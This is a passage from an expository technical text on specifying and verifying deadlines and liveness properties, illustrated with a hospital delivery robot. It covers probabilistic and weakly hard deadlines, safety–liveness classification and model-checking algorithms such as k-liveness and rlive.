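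Tran and colleagues first checked small cases automatically, with fixed values of $\Delta$ and $\Phi$. For $\Delta=2$ and $\Phi=4$, a timeout that started at $6\Phi+\Delta=26$ ticks produced no false suspicions, while one that started at $\Delta+1=3$ ticks did. Since the robots all follow the same algorithm and communicate in pairs, a model with one sender and one receiver was enough for any number of robots. They then generalised the invariants from these cases and used IVy, an interactive theorem prover, to prove both liveness requirements for all values of $\Delta$ and $\Phi$. Each proof took IVy 4 to 44 seconds, but learning the tool and completing the proofs took about four weeks.

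The Strong Completeness result gives the hospital a formula for a deadline, but the hospital has to supply the numbers. If its radio network delivers every message within 2 ticks except in the basement, a robot in the basement may exceed the deadline without any fault in the algorithm. An unknown Global Stabilization Time would weaken the guarantee further. Once again, no finite run could refute the requirement "B suspects A within 50 ticks of the crash or of stabilization, whichever comes later", because the network may not have stabilized yet.

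## Deadlines when delays are random

A radio link that loses messages at random has no maximum delay, because any number of tries in a row may fail. A robot that depends on such a link can serve every request with probability 1 and still miss whatever deadline the hospital sets, if it runs long enough. Specifiers therefore limit either the chance of a miss or the number of misses.

### A link that works nine times out of ten

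Suppose a ward sends its requests to the robot by radio. Each try takes 10 ticks and succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Once the robot has the request, it needs 90 ticks to deliver. The 120-tick deadline therefore leaves time for three tries, and the robot misses it exactly when all three fail, which has probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

If the robot gets 1,000 requests, the probability that it serves all of them in time is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. A faster radio that allows six tries before the deadline lowers the chance that any given request is late to one in a million, and raises the chance that all 1,000 are served in time to about 0.999. With $r$ tries before the deadline and $n$ requests, the probability that no request is late is $(1-0.1^r)^n$.

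| Tries before the deadline | One request misses | 1,000 requests all in time | 1,000,000 requests all in time | Endless run, all in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.37 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.000000001 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0 |

Each extra try lets the robot handle about ten times as many requests at the same risk. But for any fixed $r$, the probability in the formula approaches 0 as $n$ grows, so in an endless run the robot will miss at least one deadline with probability 1.

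With probability 1, every request eventually gets its delivery. The chance that a given request never gets through is at most $0.1^r$ for every $r$, so it is 0. Even an endless run has only countably many requests, so the chance that any of them never gets through is also 0. But the waits still exceed every limit at some point, so finitary response, which allows each run its own limit, fails with probability 1.

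A run in which every try fails has probability 0 but is still possible. Alpern and Schneider's definitions require every trace to satisfy the property, so this one run is enough to violate the response property. Ignoring runs of probability 0 has much the same effect as assuming fairness. Katoen, Song and Zhang note in *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) that, for finite Markov chains, a probabilistic logic restricted to the bounds "probability 1" and "probability above 0" coincides with ordinary branching-time logic under strong fairness. A Markov chain is a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next states.

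These figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. Suppose instead that the link is perfect except in dead spots, such as the basement, and that the robot spends a tenth of its time in them. A randomly chosen try still succeeds with probability 0.9. But if the robot usually stays in a dead spot for a long time, all tries for a request tend to fail together, and about one request in ten misses its deadline whether the radio makes three tries or six.

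### Writing the probability into the requirement

A requirement such as "99% of the executions answer each request eventually" concerns the whole set of runs, as *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) points out. Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic CTL, or PCTL, for requirements of this kind. It extends CTL, a branching-time logic, with probabilities and time limits. In the notation of Katoen and colleagues, with the time limit added, the main part of its syntax is

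$$\Phi ::= a \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2 \mid [\varphi]_{\bowtie q}, \qquad \varphi ::= \mathsf{X}\,\Phi \mid \Phi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\Phi_2 \mid \Phi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{\le k}\,\Phi_2,$$

where $a$ is a basic fact about a state, $q$ is a probability and $\bowtie$ is one of $<$, $\le$, $\ge$ and $>$. A formula $\Phi$ is true or false in a state, and a formula $\varphi$ is true or false of a run. The brackets connect the two. $[\varphi]_{\ge q}$ is true in a state if the runs that start there satisfy $\varphi$ with probability at least $q$. The operators $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ are abbreviations, as before.

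The hospital can now write a soft deadline, which the robot has to meet only with a stated probability:

$$[\Box(\mathit{request} \rightarrow [\Diamond_{\le 120}\,\mathit{deliver}]_{\ge 0.999})]_{\ge 1}.$$

In words, with probability 1, whenever a ward makes a request, the chance of a delivery within 120 ticks is at least 0.999.

To check the inner formula, one computes probabilities for a deadline of 0 ticks, then 1 tick, and so on. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability that $p \; \mathcal{U}_{\le k} \; q$ holds from state $s$, where $p$ and $q$ now stand for conditions on states, and let $\mu_s(s')$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Then

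$$x_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \text{ holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is false in } s \text{, and } p \text{ is false there or } k = 0 \\ \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,x_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the radio link it is easier to count tries than ticks. With no tries left, the chance of getting through is 0. With one try left, it is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$. With two it is $0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.99$, and with three it is $0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.99 = 0.999$, which just meets the requirement. (A controller that picks its actions to maximise this number may take greater risks when little time is left.)

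Without a deadline, there is no last try to start the calculation from, so we find the probability $x$ of eventually getting through by solving $x = 0.9 + 0.1x$, which gives $x = 1$. A larger model has one such equation per state, and if the equations have several solutions, the smallest is the right one.

The meaning of a requirement depends on where the probability is placed. The hospital's formula applies the probability 0.999 to each request separately. "With probability 0.999, every request gets its delivery within 120 ticks" applies it to the whole run, and the radio link violates this requirement because the probability that every delivery is on time is 0. PCTL can't express the second requirement directly, because it attaches a probability to each temporal operator separately. One can still express it by adding the counting monitor to the model, with a variable $\mathit{missed}$ that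 becomes true at the first late delivery and stays true, and writing $[\Box\neg\mathit{missed}]_{\ge 0.999}$.

### A limit on the risk of a whole mission

A requirement about the whole run becomes achievable if the run is finite. Suppose the robot receives 20,000 requests a year and the hospital accepts a 1% chance of one or more late deliveries in that year. If each request misses its deadline with probability at most $p$, the chance of any miss among $n$ requests is at most $np$, even if the misses are not independent. The hospital therefore needs $p \le 0.01/20{,}000$, or one in two million. On the radio link with independent failures, six tries give a yearly risk of about 2%, which is too high, and seven give 0.2%. At 10 ticks per try, seven tries require a deadline of 160 ticks.

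Engineers often state such limits per hour of operation. *From Iteration to System Failure* (Gujarati, Nasri and colleagues, 2019), a paper on deadline misses, uses the example of a million autonomous cars that each drive five hours a day, of which fewer than ten a year may break down because of electromagnetic interference. Together the cars drive about 1.8 billion hours a year, so the limit is about 5.5 failures per billion hours. For critical subsystems, the paper gives a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour as an example target. Some proposals for AI systems with formal guarantees likewise bound the probability of harm up to a stated time.

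Treating the first late job as a failure of the whole system can be too strict. A control loop that corrects a motor a hundred times a second usually keeps working if it skips one correction.

### At most m misses in any k jobs

Bernat, Burns and Liamosi (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, introduced a kind of requirement for systems that can tolerate a clearly specified number of missed deadlines. A common form, according to *SAW* (2020), a paper on a verification tool, allows at most $m$ misses among any $k$ consecutive jobs. A job is one execution of a recurring task, such as serving one request. If $x_i$ is 1 when job $i$ misses its deadline and 0 when it does not, the requirement is

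$$\forall i: \quad x_i + x_{i+1} + \dots + x_{i+k-1} \le m.$$

This is a safety property because once $m+1$ of $k$ consecutive jobs have missed their deadlines, no later job can undo the violation. A monitor only needs to store the last $k$ results. In an example from *Weakly Hard Real-Time Model for Control Systems* (Salamun, Pavić and colleagues, 2023), a task must meet four of any five consecutive deadlines, and its last five results are 11011, where 1 is a deadline met. If the next job is late, the record becomes 10110 and the monitor reports a violation.

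The notation is easy to misread because some authors count misses and others count successes. In *SAW*, (1, 4) means at most one miss in four jobs. In the older "(m,k)-firm" notation that Salamun and colleagues describe, it means at least one success in four, which allows three misses.

The length of the window matters as well as the proportion of late deliveries. "At most 25 late deliveries in any 100" sets the same proportion as "at most 1 in any 4", but it allows 25 late deliveries in a row. Gujarati and colleagues discuss an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright, which stays stable in the long run if at least 76.51% of the control steps succeed. It would crash after 33 failures in a row, and "at least 766 successes in any 1,000" permits 234 in a row. They therefore suggest adding a second constraint, such as at least one success in any four steps. They call this a "liveness"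 constraint, in quotation marks, although it is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

Weakly hard constraints also save computing power. Salamun and colleagues describe a mobile robot whose processor is fully occupied in normal operation. When the robot meets an obstacle, an extra task raises the load to 110%. The designers let the task that controls the lights and buzzer skip four of every five jobs, and the battery task skip one in five, which brings the load back to 100%. The lights then update 20 times a second instead of 100, a difference people cannot notice. The scheduler chooses which jobs to skip, so the guarantee does not depend on chance.

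On the radio link, chance decides, and a weakly hard constraint only postpones the first violation. Take "at most 1 late delivery in any 4", let $p$ be the chance that a request is late, and let $s = 1-p$. The first late delivery comes after $1/p$ requests on average. The constraint breaks if any of the next three is late too. Up to the second late delivery or the end of these three, whichever comes first, the robot handles $1 + s + s^2$ further requests on average. With probability $s^3$ all three are on time and the process starts again. The average number $E$ of requests up to the violation therefore satisfies

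$$E = \frac{1}{p} + 1 + s + s^2 + s^3E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1/p + 1 + s + s^2}{1 - s^3}.$$

Gujarati and colleagues obtained an equivalent formula with PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models. For $p = 0.001$, the average is about 335,000 requests, compared with 1,000 for the first late delivery. In their own example, a control loop runs 100 times a second and each iteration fails with probability $10^{-10}$. They expect 36,000 system failures per billion hours if a single failed iteration counts as a system failure, and about 0.00001 if the system tolerates one failed iteration in four.

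This large gain again comes from assuming that late deliveries are independent. In a dead spot, one late delivery makes the next more likely to be late, and the constraint may break at the second request. Gujarati and colleagues also give a method for models in which the chance of failure depends on the system's state, but it is practical only for fairly small problems.

One can also limit the probability that a weakly hard constraint is ever broken during a given period. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) searches for the maximum running times that designers can allow their tasks while keeping the probability of violating such constraints at a chosen level.

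### Safety and liveness of probabilistic requirements

Alpern and Schneider's definitions don't apply to the requirement "the chance of a late delivery is at most 0.001", because a single run cannot satisfy or violate it. Katoen and colleagues replace runs with probability trees. A tree branches wherever the next state is random, and each branch carries its probability. A finite beginning of the tree shows everything that can happen in the first $n$ steps and how likely each outcome is.

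The definitions of safety and liveness then stay almost the same. A requirement is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies the requirement. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the requirement. Every probabilistic requirement is again the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

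| Requirement | Class |
|---|---|
| The chance that the robot ever drops the parcel is at most 0.5 | safety |
| The chance that the robot ever drops the parcel is less than 0.5 | neither |
| The chance that the robot eventually delivers is at least 0.5 | liveness |
| The chance that the robot keeps clear until it delivers, and delivers, is at least 0.5 | neither |
| The chance that the robot delivers within 120 ticks is at least 0.999 | safety |

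The first two rows differ only in whether they allow a probability of exactly 0.5. A robot might, at each tick, drop the parcel with probability 0.4, deliver it with probability 0.4 and otherwise keep driving. The chance that it has dropped the parcel is 0.4 after one tick, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three, approaching 0.5 but never reaching it in finite time.

This robot violates "less than 0.5" because the chance that it ever drops the parcel is exactly 0.5. But in every finite beginning of its tree, the probability of a drop is below 0.5, and it would stay there if the robot never dropped the parcel after that point. No finite beginning proves the violation, so the requirement is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because a robot that drops the parcel with probability 0.6 in its first tick violates the requirement whatever it does later.

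A robot that violates "at most 0.5" has a total probability above 0.5, say 0.51. Its cumulative probability approaches 0.51 with successive ticks, so it exceeds 0.5 after finitely many ticks, and nothing later can reduce it.

A deadline removes this difference. The first 120 levels of the tree completely determine the chance of a delivery within 120 ticks, so the requirement is a safety property whether the specifier writes "at least 0.999" or "more than 0.999". A deadline likewise turns an ordinary "eventually" from a liveness property into a safety property.

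Katoen and colleagues also prove that a requirement is a safety property exactly when all its counterexamples are finite, and a liveness property exactly when it has no finite counterexample. For an upper limit on a probability, a finite counterexample is a finite set of finite runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. Suppose a supplier claims that a request misses its deadline with probability at most 0.0005. In the model of the radio link, the single run "fail, fail, fail" refutes the claim, because that run has probability 0.001.

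### Refuting a probabilistic deadline from a log

The hospital's log records late deliveries but not their probabilities. One late delivery is compatible with any chance of a miss above 0, so it cannot refute a claim that the chance is 0.001, or even one in a billion. A requirement can therefore be a safety property in Katoen and colleagues' sense even if no monitor can give a final verdict on it, because the finite evidence is part of a tree and an observer sees only one path through that tree.

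Many observations together can still make a claim hard to believe. If the chance of a miss is 0.001 and misses are independent, 1,000 requests include at least one late delivery with probability 0.63 and at least five with probability about 0.004. A hospital that counts five late deliveries in 1,000 requests therefore has good reason to reject the supplier's claim, with a small risk of being wrong. It has to choose the number of requests in advance, because repeating the test after every request and stopping at the first suspicious result could easily lead it to reject a true claim.

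Confirming a claim takes longer. If the true chance of a miss were 0.001 or more, the probability of 2,995 timely deliveries in a row would be at most 5%. At 20,000 requests a year, the hospital can collect such a series in 55 days. Supporting a claim of one in a million in the same way would take about 3 million timely deliveries in a row, or 150 years of requests. Claims that small have to rest largely on a model of the radio link, including its assumption about independence.

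All these tests need the deadline, because without one the hospital has no misses to count. Statistical model checking, which estimates a probability by simulating many runs, has the same problem, and Katoen and colleagues describe it as limited to safety properties.

Weakly hard constraints are attractive for contracts because a log is enough to prove a violation, without any statistical argument. For example, two late deliveries among four consecutive requests violate "at most 1 in any 4". However, the supplier bears the risk of bad luck. If each request is late with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the robot has about a 6% chance of breaking this constraint in a year of 20,000 requests.

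## What deadlines do to automatic verification

A model checker is a program that searches all runs of a model for one that violates a requirement. For a safety property, it looks for a bad state that the system can reach. For a liveness property, it looks for a loop that the system can repeat forever without the good event happening. A deadline lets the model checker use the simpler search for a bad state, but it adds a counter to the model, which may take much longer to search as a result. Other methods keep "eventually" in the requirement and still prove it with a safety checker.

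### Searching for a bad state or for a loop

To check that the hospital robot never touches a person, a model checker can proceed as follows.

1. Put the starting states on a list.
2. Take a state off the list. If it is bad, stop and report the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, find all states that can come next, and add those that have never been on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. No bad state is then reachable, so the property holds.

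If the requirement concerns the history of a run, the checker runs a monitor together with the model. The bad states are those in which the monitor reports a violation.

To verify "every request is eventually served", a model checker needs one extra bit to record whether a request is open. No single state violates this property, so the checker has to search for loops in which a request stays open.

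1. Find all reachable states and the steps between them.
2. Delete the states in which no request is open.
3. Divide the remaining states into groups in which every state can reach every other. These groups are the graph's strongly connected components.
4. Discard the groups that contain no fair loop. For example, if the robot could board a free lift in every state of a group but no step in the group boards it, weak fairness forbids the robot to stay there forever.
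5. If a group with a loop remains, report a path to it and a fair loop inside it. If none remains, the property holds.

Strong fairness makes the fourth step harder. If the lift is free in only some states of the group, the checker removes those states and divides the rest again, because a smaller loop that avoids them may be fair. TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC* describes a similar procedure for TLC, the model checker for Lamport's specification language. TLC combines the states with a record of what the formula still requires and searches the components for a cycle that violates the property.

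In *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) note that the time to check a simple safety or liveness property grows in proportion to the size of the model. This applies to checkers that list states one by one. Large models require symbolic checkers, which describe sets of states with formulas over bits. Kupferman explains that safety properties have a significant advantage in symbolic checking because the checker does not have to reason about cycles.

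The difference between checking safety and checking liveness also shows up in practice. *Formally Verified Lock-Free Software Transactional Memory for Scientific Measurement* (2026) uses TLA+ to verify a way for program threads to share data without locks. Two models with three threads, at 137 million and 541 million states, passed both the safety and liveness checks, but for one model with two threads only the safety check finished. For timed automata, checking whether a state can be reached and checking whether a liveness property holds are both PSPACE-complete in general. However, Herbreteau, Srivathsan and colleagues present a family of automata in *Why liveness for timed automata is hard, and what we can* for which the standard algorithm decides reachability in polynomial time, while checking liveness remains PSPACE-hard.

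### The cost of a counter

Suppose the robot's model has one million states. The liveness check adds a bit for an open request, so it searches for a loop among at most two million states. A 600-tick deadline replaces the bit with a counter that has 601 values ("none" and the ages 0 to 599), plus a state for a missed deadline. The verifier then searches for a bad state among up to about 600 million states.

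A symbolic checker needs 20 bits for a million states and 10 more for a counter that runs to 600 ticks. Doubling the deadline to 1,200 ticks adds only one bit. But a small number of bits doesn't mean little work, because a checker that explores the model one tick at a time needs at least 600 rounds before the counter can reach 600.

Each request that needs its own counter multiplies the number of states. Two wards with a counter each can turn a million states into 361 billion, and five wards can turn them into about $8 \times 10^{19}$, with 50 extra bits per state. The hospital can often avoid this by checking one ward's deadline at a time, since the robot meets all the deadlines if and only if it meets each one. Five searches of 600 million states each take much less computation than one search with five counters. This doesn't help if the robot uses the requests' ages, for example to serve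 the ward that has waited longest, because the model must then include all the counters.

The counter adds little work if the checker finds an invariant that relates the count to the robot's progress. In the corridor without visitors, the ranking function $r$ starts at 20 and falls by 1 at each step, while the age $a$ of the request rises by 1. The invariant $a + r = 20$ therefore holds until the robot arrives, so the robot never needs more than 20 steps. A corridor of a thousand cells would need an invariant of the same form with a larger number. Modern safety checkers search for such invariants, so the size of the state space is only a rough guide to how long a proof will take.

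### Short formulas and hard problems

In ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), a 600-tick deadline requires "next" operators nested 600 deep. Heim and Dimitrova's *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* uses an extension of a safety fragment of LTL in which the deadline is a number attached to the operator, which can make formulas exponentially shorter. A deadline of a million ticks takes seven decimal digits, or 20 binary digits, instead of a million nested operators.

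This also explains why the same problem looks harder in the shorter notation. Complexity theorists measure a checker's time and memory against the length of its input. The counter needs a million values in either notation, but that number is proportional to the length of the long formula and exponential in the length of the short one.

A tool can check "$a$ within 50 ticks" by expanding it into "$a$ now, or $a$ within 49 ticks from the next tick", then expanding the second half, and so on. Heim and Dimitrova replace this chain of formulas with a single formula and a countdown timer. The timer can still take every value in the countdown, but the tool does not have to construct a separate formula for each.

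Mission-time LTL, or MLTL, puts an interval of whole numbers on every temporal operator and applies the formula to a finite trace. It is one of the logics that engineers use for requirements on aircraft. Let $\pi$ be the trace, $|\pi|$ its length and $\pi_i$ the part of it that starts at position $i$. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, define "until" by

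$$\pi \models \varphi \; \mathcal{U}_{[a,b]} \; \psi \iff |\pi| > a \text{ and } \exists i \in [a,b],\, i < |\pi|: \; \pi_i \models \psi \text{ and } \forall j \in [a,b],\, j < i: \; \pi_j \models \varphi.$$

Here $\varphi$ has to hold only from tick $a$ on, whereas most other logics require it from the start. The operators "eventually" and "always" follow from "until" as usual. For a shift of 28,800 ticks, the hospital could write

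$$\Box_{[0,28680]}(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,120]}\,\mathit{deliver}).$$

The outer interval ends 120 ticks before the shift does, so the formula sets no deadline for requests that arrive less than 120 ticks before the shift ends. A trace of the whole shift is therefore always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

Li and colleagues study satisfiability, the question of whether any trace satisfies a formula. Checking satisfiability helps find mistakes in specifications. For instance, it would reveal that no request can satisfy both a 120-second deadline and a rule that samples rest for 150 seconds. They prove that satisfiability for MLTL is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, here a trace, in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long. Unrolling the intervals into nested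 "next" operators gives a formula whose length is proportional to the largest bound. If any trace satisfies this formula, then some trace no longer than the formula does.

To show that the problem is this hard, Li and colleagues describe the computation of a machine that runs for $2^k$ steps with a formula. The trace lists the machine's entire memory after each step, so a memory cell's contents before and after a step are $2^k$ positions apart. A formula of length proportional to $k$ can relate them because the number $2^k$ takes only about $k$ binary digits to write.

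If every interval starts at 0, satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. The proof relies on the fact that when the same "until" is due within 50 ticks and also within 80 ticks, the first obligation implies the second, so the second can be dropped. The hospital's counter ignores newer requests for the same reason. Intervals that start later do not allow this. Suppose a parcel must arrive between 100 and 120 ticks after its request. A delivery at tick 110 is on time for a request made at tick 0 but too early for one made at tick 30, so each request needs its own counter. The hospital's formula belongs to the easier class, which Li and colleagues say is more common in practice.

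In their experiments, a translation for the model checker nuXmv worked best for intervals below 100, and a translation for Z3, a solver that can reason about numbers directly, worked best for larger ones. *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic* (Kosaian, Wang and Sloan, 2025) has since formalised the logic in the proof assistant Isabelle, so that a computer can check proofs about it.

Real-valued time makes satisfiability and model checking much harder. Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) attaches intervals of real time to the operators of LTL, and no algorithm can decide either problem for all MTL formulas over infinite traces. One remedy is to forbid exact times such as "a delivery exactly 60 seconds later". The best-known logic with this restriction is MITL. Its satisfiability problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it can require exponential memory.

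In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell study Safety MTL, which allows exact times but forbids unlimited waits. Once negations have been moved inward to the basic events, every "until" and "eventually" must have a finite interval. "Always" may remain unlimited, so the logic can express bounded response but not ordinary response. Algorithms exist for satisfiability, model checking and deciding whether one specification implies another. Ouaknine and Worrell's proof that full MTL is undecidable relies on a formula of the form $\Box\Diamond p$, which Safety MTL excludes.

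The decidability result for Safety MTL has two conditions. Each trace must be a sequence of time-stamped events, because Safety MTL is undecidable if the logic refers to the state at every instant. The traces must also exclude Zeno runs, so that time passes every deadline. Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *On the Decidability and Complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Words* that even full MTL is decidable when traces are finite, but the complexity is non-primitive recursive. The algorithm's running time therefore grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

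| Logic | Time | Restriction | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | ticks | limits only through nested "next" | PSPACE-complete |
| MLTL, intervals from 0 | ticks | every operator has a limit | PSPACE-complete |
| MLTL | ticks | every operator has a limit | NEXPTIME-complete |
| MITL | real | no exact times | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Safety MTL | real | every "until" has a limit | decidable |
| MTL, infinite traces | real | none | undecidable |

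These are worst cases over all formulas of each logic. A hospital that checks one bounded response property on a finite model needs only the counter.

### Recording a state and waiting for it to return

A verifier can keep "eventually" in the requirement and still use a safety checker, for example by choosing a deadline so long that every model satisfying the requirement also meets it. In a finite model with $n$ states and no fairness assumptions, an event that must eventually happen does so in fewer than $n$ steps, so a counter up to $n$ is enough. Biere and colleagues describe this translation but call it "extremely inefficient", because every check has to run for at least $n$ rounds.

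One translation of liveness into safety looks for a loop directly. It adds an initially empty copy of the state variables and a switch that the checker may turn on once, at any moment, to store the current state in the copy. If the model later returns to the stored state and the good event has not happened, the model can repeat that loop forever, so the translation defines this return as a bad state. A safety checker tries every possible moment for turning on the switch, so it finds such a loop if one exists.

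Suppose the robot goes from its bay to the corridor, the lift and the ward, and then back to the bay. These four places are the states of the model. At each tick, the input is whether the way is clear. If the way is clear, the robot moves to the next place, and otherwise it waits. The fairness assumption is that the way is clear infinitely often, and the requirement is that the robot eventually reaches the ward. No deadline in ticks would hold, because people may block the way for any length of time.

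Suppose a software fault lets the robot go back from the lift to the corridor. Two extra bits record whether the way has been clear since the switch was turned on and whether the robot has ever reached the ward. If the way is clear throughout and the checker turns on the switch at tick 1, the search finds the following run.

| Tick | Place | Stored place | Clear since storing? | Ward reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
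| 0 | bay | none | no | no |
| 1 | corridor | none | no | no |
| 2 | lift | corridor | yes | no |
| 3 | corridor | corridor | yes | no |

The state at tick 3 is bad because the robot can repeat the last two moves forever without breaking the fairness assumption. Without the fault, the robot can return to a stored place only by waiting there or by going all the way round. If it waits, the "clear" bit stays at "no", so the checker ignores the loop as unfair. If it goes round, it passes the ward. No bad state is therefore reachable, which proves that the robot eventually reaches the ward, with no limit on the number of ticks.

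The copy greatly increases the work for a checker that lists states. Without fairness assumptions, $n$ states can become $2n(n+1)$, so a million states can become two trillion, over 3,000 times as many as with the 600-tick counter. Each fairness assumption adds a bit and can double the number again. A symbolic checker needs about 20 more bits for the copy, and its search can be short. If the original model needs at most 100 steps to get from any state to any other state it can reach from there, the new search ends within 403 rounds, again without fairness assumptions. The search with a counter up to $n$ would take at least a million rounds.

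Biere and colleagues tested the translation on a protocol in which devices on a FireWire cable elect a leader. Two competing devices may repeatedly choose the same waiting time, so the proof assumes that their choices eventually differ. For four devices with two ports each, the ordinary liveness check took 129 rounds and 357 seconds, while the translated check took 36 rounds and 1,376 seconds. Although slower here, the translation works with tools that can check only safety properties, and it produces counterexamples of minimal length.

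Verifiers still translate liveness properties into safety properties. *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability* (2025) argues that developers of program verifiers can concentrate on safety and use this translation for liveness in finite systems. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), which turns C programs into circuits, applies a simplified version because many hardware model checkers do not support liveness properties directly. The paper also warns that the loops found this way can become much longer, which makes verification harder.

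### Counting occurrences instead of ticks

Claessen and Sörensson, in *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts*, also reduce liveness to safety, but without storing a state. Their algorithm, k-liveness, works on requirements of the form "from some moment on, $q$ always holds", and every LTL formula can be reduced to this form. A deadline in ticks doesn't work here, as we saw with the robot that may stay in its bay for any length of time before its only trip. The algorithm therefore limits how many times $q$ may be false, regardless of when.

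For the robot with four places, let $q$ be false at every tick when the way is clear but the robot has not yet reached the ward. The checker tries to prove that $q$ is false at most $k$ times, starting with $k=0$. Clear ticks in the bay, the corridor and the lift refute $k=0$, $k=1$ and $k=2$ in turn. The claim holds for $k=3$ because the third clear tick takes the robot from the lift to the ward. Since the way is clear infinitely often, the robot must reach the ward.

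Each of these claims is a safety property, because a run with more than $k$ occurrences violates it for good. If the liveness property holds in a finite model, some $k$ works, for the same reason that a uniform bound exists. If $q$ could be false more often than the model has states, the system could forever repeat a loop in which $q$ is false at some point.

The number $k$ can also help to set a deadline. If the hospital can guarantee that people never block the robot for more than 20 ticks in a row, each of the three clear ticks comes after at most 20 blocked ones, and the robot reaches the ward by tick 63. The verifier can prove $k=3$ before anyone has measured how long visitors stand in the corridor, and the hospital can add the 20-tick limit later.

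No $k$ works for the faulty robot, so the checker would increase $k$ forever. Claessen and Sörensson therefore recommend running a separate search for loops at the same time. Their tool combined the two methods and won the liveness track of the 2011 Hardware Model Checking Competition.

Of 52 problems from that competition, about half needed only a $k$ below 10. Some circuits that contain counters need a very large $k$. In one case, the basic algorithm had reached $k=625$ when it ran out of time. A preliminary analysis solved the same problem almost instantly with $k=0$. It looks for signals that stay true once they become true. Such a signal must stop changing at some point, so the checker can assume that it already has.

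Claessen and Sörensson's experiments also show that using fewer bits does not always make a proof faster. Their algorithm normally adds one bit each time $k$ increases by 1. When they used a binary counter instead, which needs far fewer bits, some problems were solved slightly faster, but many more took considerably longer. Starting with the right $k$ was also much slower than working up to it, perhaps because the failed attempts yield useful facts about the model. A 600-tick counter needs 10 bits, but that number may likewise be a poor guide to the checking time.

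Later algorithms combine counting with a search for loops. *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR*, by Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner, combines k-liveness with an algorithm that finds states that can't lie on a fair loop. *Avoiding the Shoals*, by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, presents rlive, which looks for a reachable state where $q$ is false, then for another one reachable from it, and so on. If a state comes up twice, rlive has found a violation. If rlive can't find another such state, the safety checker's proof gives a set of states from which $q$ can be false only finitely often, and rlive avoids these states from then on.

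rlive solved 159 of 223 benchmarks when given an hour for each. A combination of k-liveness with a loop search solved 146, and the state-recording translation solved 139. Xia and colleagues had to take their benchmarks from the 2015 and 2017 competitions because later editions had no liveness track.

A "yes" from a liveness checker is also harder to verify independently. For a safety property, the checker can supply an invariant that a simple program can use to confirm that every step preserves it. *Certifying rlive*, a 2025 paper by Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, describes proof generation as much more complex for liveness than for safety and develops a proof strategy for rlive.

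### Models with infinitely many states

State recording and k-liveness can both fail when a model has infinitely many states. If a faulty robot never delivers but adds a line to its log at every tick, it never returns to an earlier state, so state recording would find no loop and wrongly report that the robot delivers. k-liveness fails when the technician may enter any number of test laps, because no single $k$ covers all runs and the checker increases $k$ forever.

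*Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, by Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2025), addressed both problems by merging the states into finitely many groups and adding ranking arguments. For the test laps, the checker might distinguish only whether any laps remain. This coarse model has a loop in which laps always remain, and the checker finds that the real robot can follow it for any finite number of rounds. It then finds a ranking function, the number of remaining laps, which falls each round, and excludes the loop. The extended algorithm solved more benchmarks than the best earlier method and was faster on average, though on some models it may never finish.

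With a deadline, the checker doesn't need to look for infinitely long violations, even if the model is infinite. But to prove that the robot never misses the deadline, the checker still needs an invariant that relates the clock to the robot's progress. Finding one may be as hard as finding a ranking function.

### What hardware verifiers choose

Chip designers face the same choice when they check that a circuit never hangs. *Forward Progress Checks in Formal Verification*, Garg's experience report from NVIDIA, compares safety and liveness assertions (requirements written alongside the circuit's code) on several data-transport designs. The liveness assertions were easier to write, covered more of the design, and found about four times as many progress bugs. But they were much harder to prove, and some proofs took 48 to 96 hours of processor time.

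Most of the safety assertions in the report contained no deadline, so the factor of four does not compare "eventually" with a deadline. The assertions checked for particular causes of a hang, such as an overflowing buffer or an invalid state, which the engineers had to think of in advance. The safety checks also ran under more restrictive assumptions about the circuit's inputs, which may have hidden some bugs. Garg describes one check with a time limit, for a circuit that needs at most $N$ clock cycles to produce its output. The limit applies only while nothing stalls the system, much like a delivery deadline that stops counting when visitors block the corridor.

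Many proofs stop early, after covering only runs up to a certain length. Garg considers such a partial result useful for a safety assertion but advises engineers to treat it as a failure for a liveness assertion. Deadlines can have the same problem. A search that covers only 100 ticks from the starting state can't find a violation of a 600-tick deadline, because the shortest violation takes 600 ticks. A partial result is informative about the deadline only if the search goes beyond 600 ticks.

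A small slip in wording can also make a liveness assertion useless. In the assertion language Garg uses, the obvious way to write "B follows A at some point" is weak, so the assertion passes even if B never happens. To require B, the engineer has to add the keyword "strong" or use a special operator for "eventually".

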